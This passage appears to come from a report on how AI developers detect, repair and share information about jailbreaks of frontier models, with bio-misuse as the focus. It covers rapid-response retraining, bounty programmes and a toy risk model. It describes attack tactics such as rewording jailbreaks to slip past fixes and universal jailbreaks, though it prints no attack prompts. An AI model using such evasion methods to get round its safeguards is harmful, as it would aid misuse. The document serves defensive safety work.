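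| Reproduce it | Repeat the attack on the current version | Success rate over repeated tries |
| Rate its severity | Check how many requests it works on, how useful the answers are and how much skill it takes | Share of a fixed set of harmful requests answered, and hours until staff agree a rating |
| Fix it | Retrain a classifier, change a rule or limit access | Days from detection to a live fix, and the change in over-refusal |
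| Test variants | Alter the attack in ways that the fix did not use | Success rate of the unseen variants |
| Add it to the regression set | Run the stored attacks against every new version | Share of stored attacks that work again |

Each of the four ways of finding attacks can catch some that the others miss. Logs contain attacks that people have used on this product. A bounty pays outsiders to find a weakness, ideally before anyone misuses it. Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking and how, such as jailbreaks for sale on criminal markets. Reports from independent researchers may reveal an attack that first appeared on another company's model.

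A jailbreak report may be right even if staff can't reproduce it at first, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works one time in five, three tries will all fail about half the time (0.8^3).

Staff can often block the exact wording of an attack within minutes, but an attacker can get around the block by changing a few words. Testing variants of the attack shows whether the fix blocks the method or only one example of it. Some of those variants should stay out of the training data, or the test will only measure whether the safeguard has memorized them.

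### What a day of delay costs

Suppose four people a day succeed with a new attack. The developer takes seven days to detect it and three more to fix it, so 40 people succeed (4 × 10). If the developer halves the detection time to 3.5 days, 26 people succeed, 14 fewer. Halving the repair time instead would reduce the total by only six.

A delay does more harm if the attack spreads. If one person succeeds on the first day, two on the second and so on, 55 people will have succeeded after ten days. Cutting the total delay to seven days would reduce this to 28. A 30% shorter delay therefore prevents about half of the successes, because the most people succeed in the last days before a fix.

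Success here means getting an answer the safeguards should have blocked, and most people who manage that will not be planning a biological attack. Even so, the developer can use the count to decide whether to spend money on faster detection or faster repair. Once staff know what a jailbreak looks like, they can search the stored logs for earlier uses to find out when it began and whom it helped.

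### Searching for something rare

Reading a random sample of ordinary conversations may not reveal attacks that the automatic checks missed. Suppose staff read 3,000 conversations that no safeguard had flagged and find no misuse. The true rate could still be 0.1%, because at that rate a sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no misuse. In 10 million conversations, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 cases of misuse.

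If only ten of the 10 million conversations were harmful, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would need to read about 2.6 million conversations, which would take more than 200,000 hours at five minutes each. Random sampling can set an upper limit on the rate of common failures, but it isn't a practical way to find misuse this rare.

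Staff have to look where misuse is more likely, such as in conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold or came from accounts with earlier warnings. They can also look for traffic unlike anything in the safeguard's training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The system turns each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from one another, then groups them by similarity.

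The system shows a group to staff only when it has at least 30 members. This minimum is sensible for the gambling requests and misinformation that Sangfor's customers worry about, because it filters out isolated odd cases. In biology, a developer would not want to wait for 30 similar conversations before anyone reviewed them.

### Rapid response, from experiment to daily use

In November 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues argued in *Rapid Response* that developers should not count on any safeguard to resist every attack, and should prepare to block new attacks soon after seeing them. New defences kept failing within hours of their release, and a decade of similar research on image recognition had made limited progress.

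The researchers, several of them from Anthropic, tested the idea on six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, they gave a language model one successful example and had it write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then used these imitations, along with ordinary requests, to retrain the classifier that checked users' inputs. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack, and by a factor of more than 15 for modified versions that the researchers had kept out of training. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

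Much of this improvement came from the imitations. With only the original examples, attacks of both sorts still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, versus 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

The smaller factor matters more in practice, since attackers change a method once it stops working. If an attack had succeeded half the time, a 15-fold reduction would leave its variants succeeding about 3% of the time. Someone who tried 20 variants would still have nearly an even chance that at least one would succeed, if the tries were independent. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and they did not test attackers who knew how the defence worked.

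Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published a few months later, also rely on generated examples. By 2026, Sangfor was using a complete repair cycle on live traffic. After staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, other checks remove low-quality ones, and the company retrains its small guard model. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while a repair by hand takes 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

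It was important to include harmless examples in the repair. On one unfamiliar style of writing, the original guard model caught 97% of harmful messages but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the repair, it still caught about 98% of harmful messages and blocked fewer than 2% of harmless ones. A company that measured only how many attacks it stopped would have missed the original model's high rate of false alarms.

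Sangfor also has a regression test that scores each version out of 100, penalising both missed attacks and false alarms. A new version can go live only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and no more than five points below the previous version on any earlier one. In theory, a safeguard could lose five points on an earlier threat at every update and still pass each time. This did not happen here, as the score on the first new threat was 96.65 after the repair for that threat and 96.24 five versions later. Comparing each version with the best earlier score as well as the last one would rule out this gradual decline.

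These results come from the company itself. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, none of them specific to biology. The 16 to 24 hours are counted from when staff start to confirm a threat, so they exclude the time an attack went unnoticed, which may be longer.

### How fast a repair has to be

Whether a repair within a day is fast enough may depend on the kind of misuse. Peng and colleagues expected rapid response to work best when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer can block the attack partway through. If a single answer could cause serious harm, a repair the next day would be too late.

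Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn this reasoning into a calculation for a hypothetical developer. Their safety case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who has spent time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attackers.

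Safeguards reduce the risk by making misuse take longer. A novice who makes five requests a day would finish 100 requests in 20 days. If red-teaming suggests that evading the safeguards 100 times takes another 40 days, the novice would finish on day 60. Suppose 30% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60. The safeguards then stop five in six of those who would otherwise have finished. A universal jailbreak removes most of the extra 40 days, so the risk rises again.

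The risk of misuse doesn't rise as soon as a universal jailbreak appears, because attackers still need time to use the answers. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. Their hypothetical developer promises to bring the risk down within one month of detecting a jailbreak, if necessary by restricting access to the model. If it needs the full month, it has at most two months to detect the jailbreak. A developer that took ten weeks would exceed the limit even if it kept its promise.

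The three-month figure depends on parameters that nobody knows well, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model. They also assume that a new jailbreak does not change the number of attempts. A widely publicised jailbreak might lead more people to try, and the risk would then pass the limit sooner. The method is more useful than the figure because it gives a developer a reason for its repair deadline and shows which assumptions the deadline depends on.

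The safety case also covers how to test the repairs. Red-teamers who find a universal jailbreak could rush through a list of test questions before the next daily update, while a real attacker would have to do other work between questions. Clymer and colleagues therefore run an update every 24 hours or once red-teamers have received as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day, whichever comes first. If red-teamers rarely find a jailbreak, there are few repairs to judge, so the developer can make several edited versions of each jailbreak and give them to different red-teamers to see how far each version gets before the repairs stop it.

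### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

A bounty programme keeps outsiders looking for jailbreaks after the pre-release campaign ends. OpenAI has run several for biology, each with a fixed challenge that entrants try to defeat with one prompt. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent and had ten questions on biological and chemical safety.

| Programme | Challenge | Highest reward |
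|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, from August 2025 | One prompt that answers all ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | One prompt that answers all five questions, in the Codex desktop app only | $25,000 |
| Ongoing private programme, from July 2026 | A universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, with later models to follow | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts. This was a good idea because a real attacker has no reason to use only one prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) lists only smaller awards for partial success, at the company's discretion.

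The change from ten questions to five makes the rounds hard to compare. If a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently, it will work on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. More winners in the later round would not necessarily mean weaker safeguards.

In *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. The reward now exceeds what the novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model could pay, so a seller would earn more for a jailbreak from OpenAI than from one such novice. A richer group could still outbid OpenAI, and a seller could sell the same jailbreak to several buyers. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers also buy jailbreaks on criminal markets whenever a novice could afford them.

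Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. This prevents working jailbreaks from spreading, but outsiders learn only what OpenAI chooses to share. The July announcement gives the terms but does not report whether anyone won the earlier rewards. Anthropic has disclosed more about its own bounty testing. Outside experts beat one version of its classifiers that bounty participants had not beaten. This suggests that a bounty with no winners is weak evidence of safety unless the best attackers take part.

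*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, a 2026 paper on AI in biology, recommends safety bug bounties, among other measures. Bounties are cheap compared with the 200,000 GPU-hours OpenAI used to attack Astra, because the company pays the full reward only when somebody succeeds. They are worse at finding weaknesses outside the challenge, such as harm spread over many steps of an agent's work.

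### Misuse queries and banned accounts

Misuse of released models is the most direct evidence of what safeguards face, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Known cases include accounts that OpenAI banned after questions about poisons and biological weapons, and scientists whom Anthropic banned after they hid the purpose of their work.

Neither case gives a rate of dangerous misuse. People who ask about poisons include novelists, worried parents and amateur red-teamers, and a count of queries doesn't show how many got a useful answer. A ban shows that the company thought it had enough evidence to act, but doesn't show that it stopped an attack.

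Trends in the number of bans are also ambiguous. The number can rise because more people misuse a model, the developer gets better at catching them, or the developer lowers its standard for a ban, and it can fall because attackers learn to hide. The developer would learn more by recording how long each account was active before the ban, how many useful answers it got, and whether the same person came back.

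Comparing two sources of reports can give a rough idea of how much misuse the developer misses. Suppose monitoring identifies 40 accounts and tips from outsiders identify 20, with 10 accounts on both lists. Monitoring caught half of the accounts in the tips. If it also caught half of the rest, its 40 accounts are half of the total, so there are about 80 accounts and 30 are on neither list. This estimate assumes the two sources are independent. If both mostly find careless people, they miss the careful ones, and the true total is higher than the estimate.

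### Sharing attacks between companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. Suppose an attack appears on three companies' models on the same day and succeeds four times a day on each. The companies take 7, 14 and 21 days to detect it, and each takes three more days to fix it. In total, the attack succeeds 204 times. If the first company tells the others on day seven, all three finish the fix on day ten and the total falls to 120.

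In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, who include the largest developers, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and other attempts to get past safeguards. Its *Progress Update* says that members can share working examples as well as descriptions, and that they have begun sharing information under the agreement. Working examples are especially useful because the receiving company can generate variants and test them the same day.

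The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for nine categories of safety and security work, including improving defences, testing models and generating training data to close known gaps. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no numbers or examples.

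The list does not include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's comparison, or the developers of the leading Chinese open-weight models. These companies may therefore miss out on others' experience, even though they could gain the most from it. The Forum is working to bring in more companies and is looking at how to share information with governments.

It also explains that companies hold back because they fear that disclosing a weakness will bring a penalty from a regulator, help a competitor or expose them to a lawsuit, and because they are often unsure what the law allows them to share. The Forum had to design its agreement to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Clearer legal protection would probably help most with the uncertainty about what can be shared, since a company's lawyers are likely to advise against sharing when the rules are unclear.

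The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company has to notify a public authority about a defined event. It worries that companies would share less if telling each other about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it. That concern is reasonable, though the Forum represents the companies that would have to report. Under its approach, near misses and early warning signs would mostly stay in voluntary channels, and a regulator might never hear of them. A rule could avoid both problems by requiring companies to report serious incidents and protecting them from punishment for information they share about smaller ones.

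Companies could also pool signs of misuse by particular people. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND plan with nine measures against a large AI-enabled biological attack, including actively looking for signs of misuse. Pooling would help most against someone who splits a project between several companies' models. Suppose the odds that a user is planning harm are 1 to 10,000, and three companies each see the user behave in a way that is 20 times as common among people planning harm as among ordinary users. Each company alone would put the probability at 0.2%, too low to justify a review. If the signals are independent, combining them raises it to 44%.

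To combine the signals, the companies would have to establish that the three accounts belong to one person, and to exchange information about users who are nearly all innocent. Sharing a jailbreak raises far fewer privacy problems than sharing a suspicion about a named biologist. Companies could start by sharing details of only the accounts they have already banned, but this would miss the person whose activity looks harmless to each company.

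Governments have information about biological threats that companies lack. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI developers need this information to build meaningful safeguards, and that federal agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand what the models can do. It compares this with cybersecurity, where government and industry already exchange threat information. A developer that knew which groups were trying to obtain weapons could search its logs for those groups rather than for every alarming word.

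### What developers keep private

OpenAI calls the safeguards section of its Astra card a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers. The company also tests its safeguards against three detailed scenarios it developed, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It showed this material to selected outsiders for feedback but did not publish it. Withholding such scenarios is right, because a list of them would describe the most worrying routes to a weapon.

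The case for secrecy is weaker for the measures in the repair cycle. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra mentions regression testing without giving the number of stored jailbreaks or the share that the model resisted. The bounty announcement lists the rewards but no results, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief describes improvements without giving detection or repair times. A reader could not judge from these documents whether a company could meet a one-month deadline like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

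Publishing current repair times could help attackers by showing how long a new jailbreak is likely to last. Developers could reduce this risk by waiting six months to publish the number of confirmed attacks, the typical time to detect and fix them, and the success rate of variants after the fix. Outsiders could still compare companies and see whether repairs were getting faster, but attackers would learn little about current safeguards.
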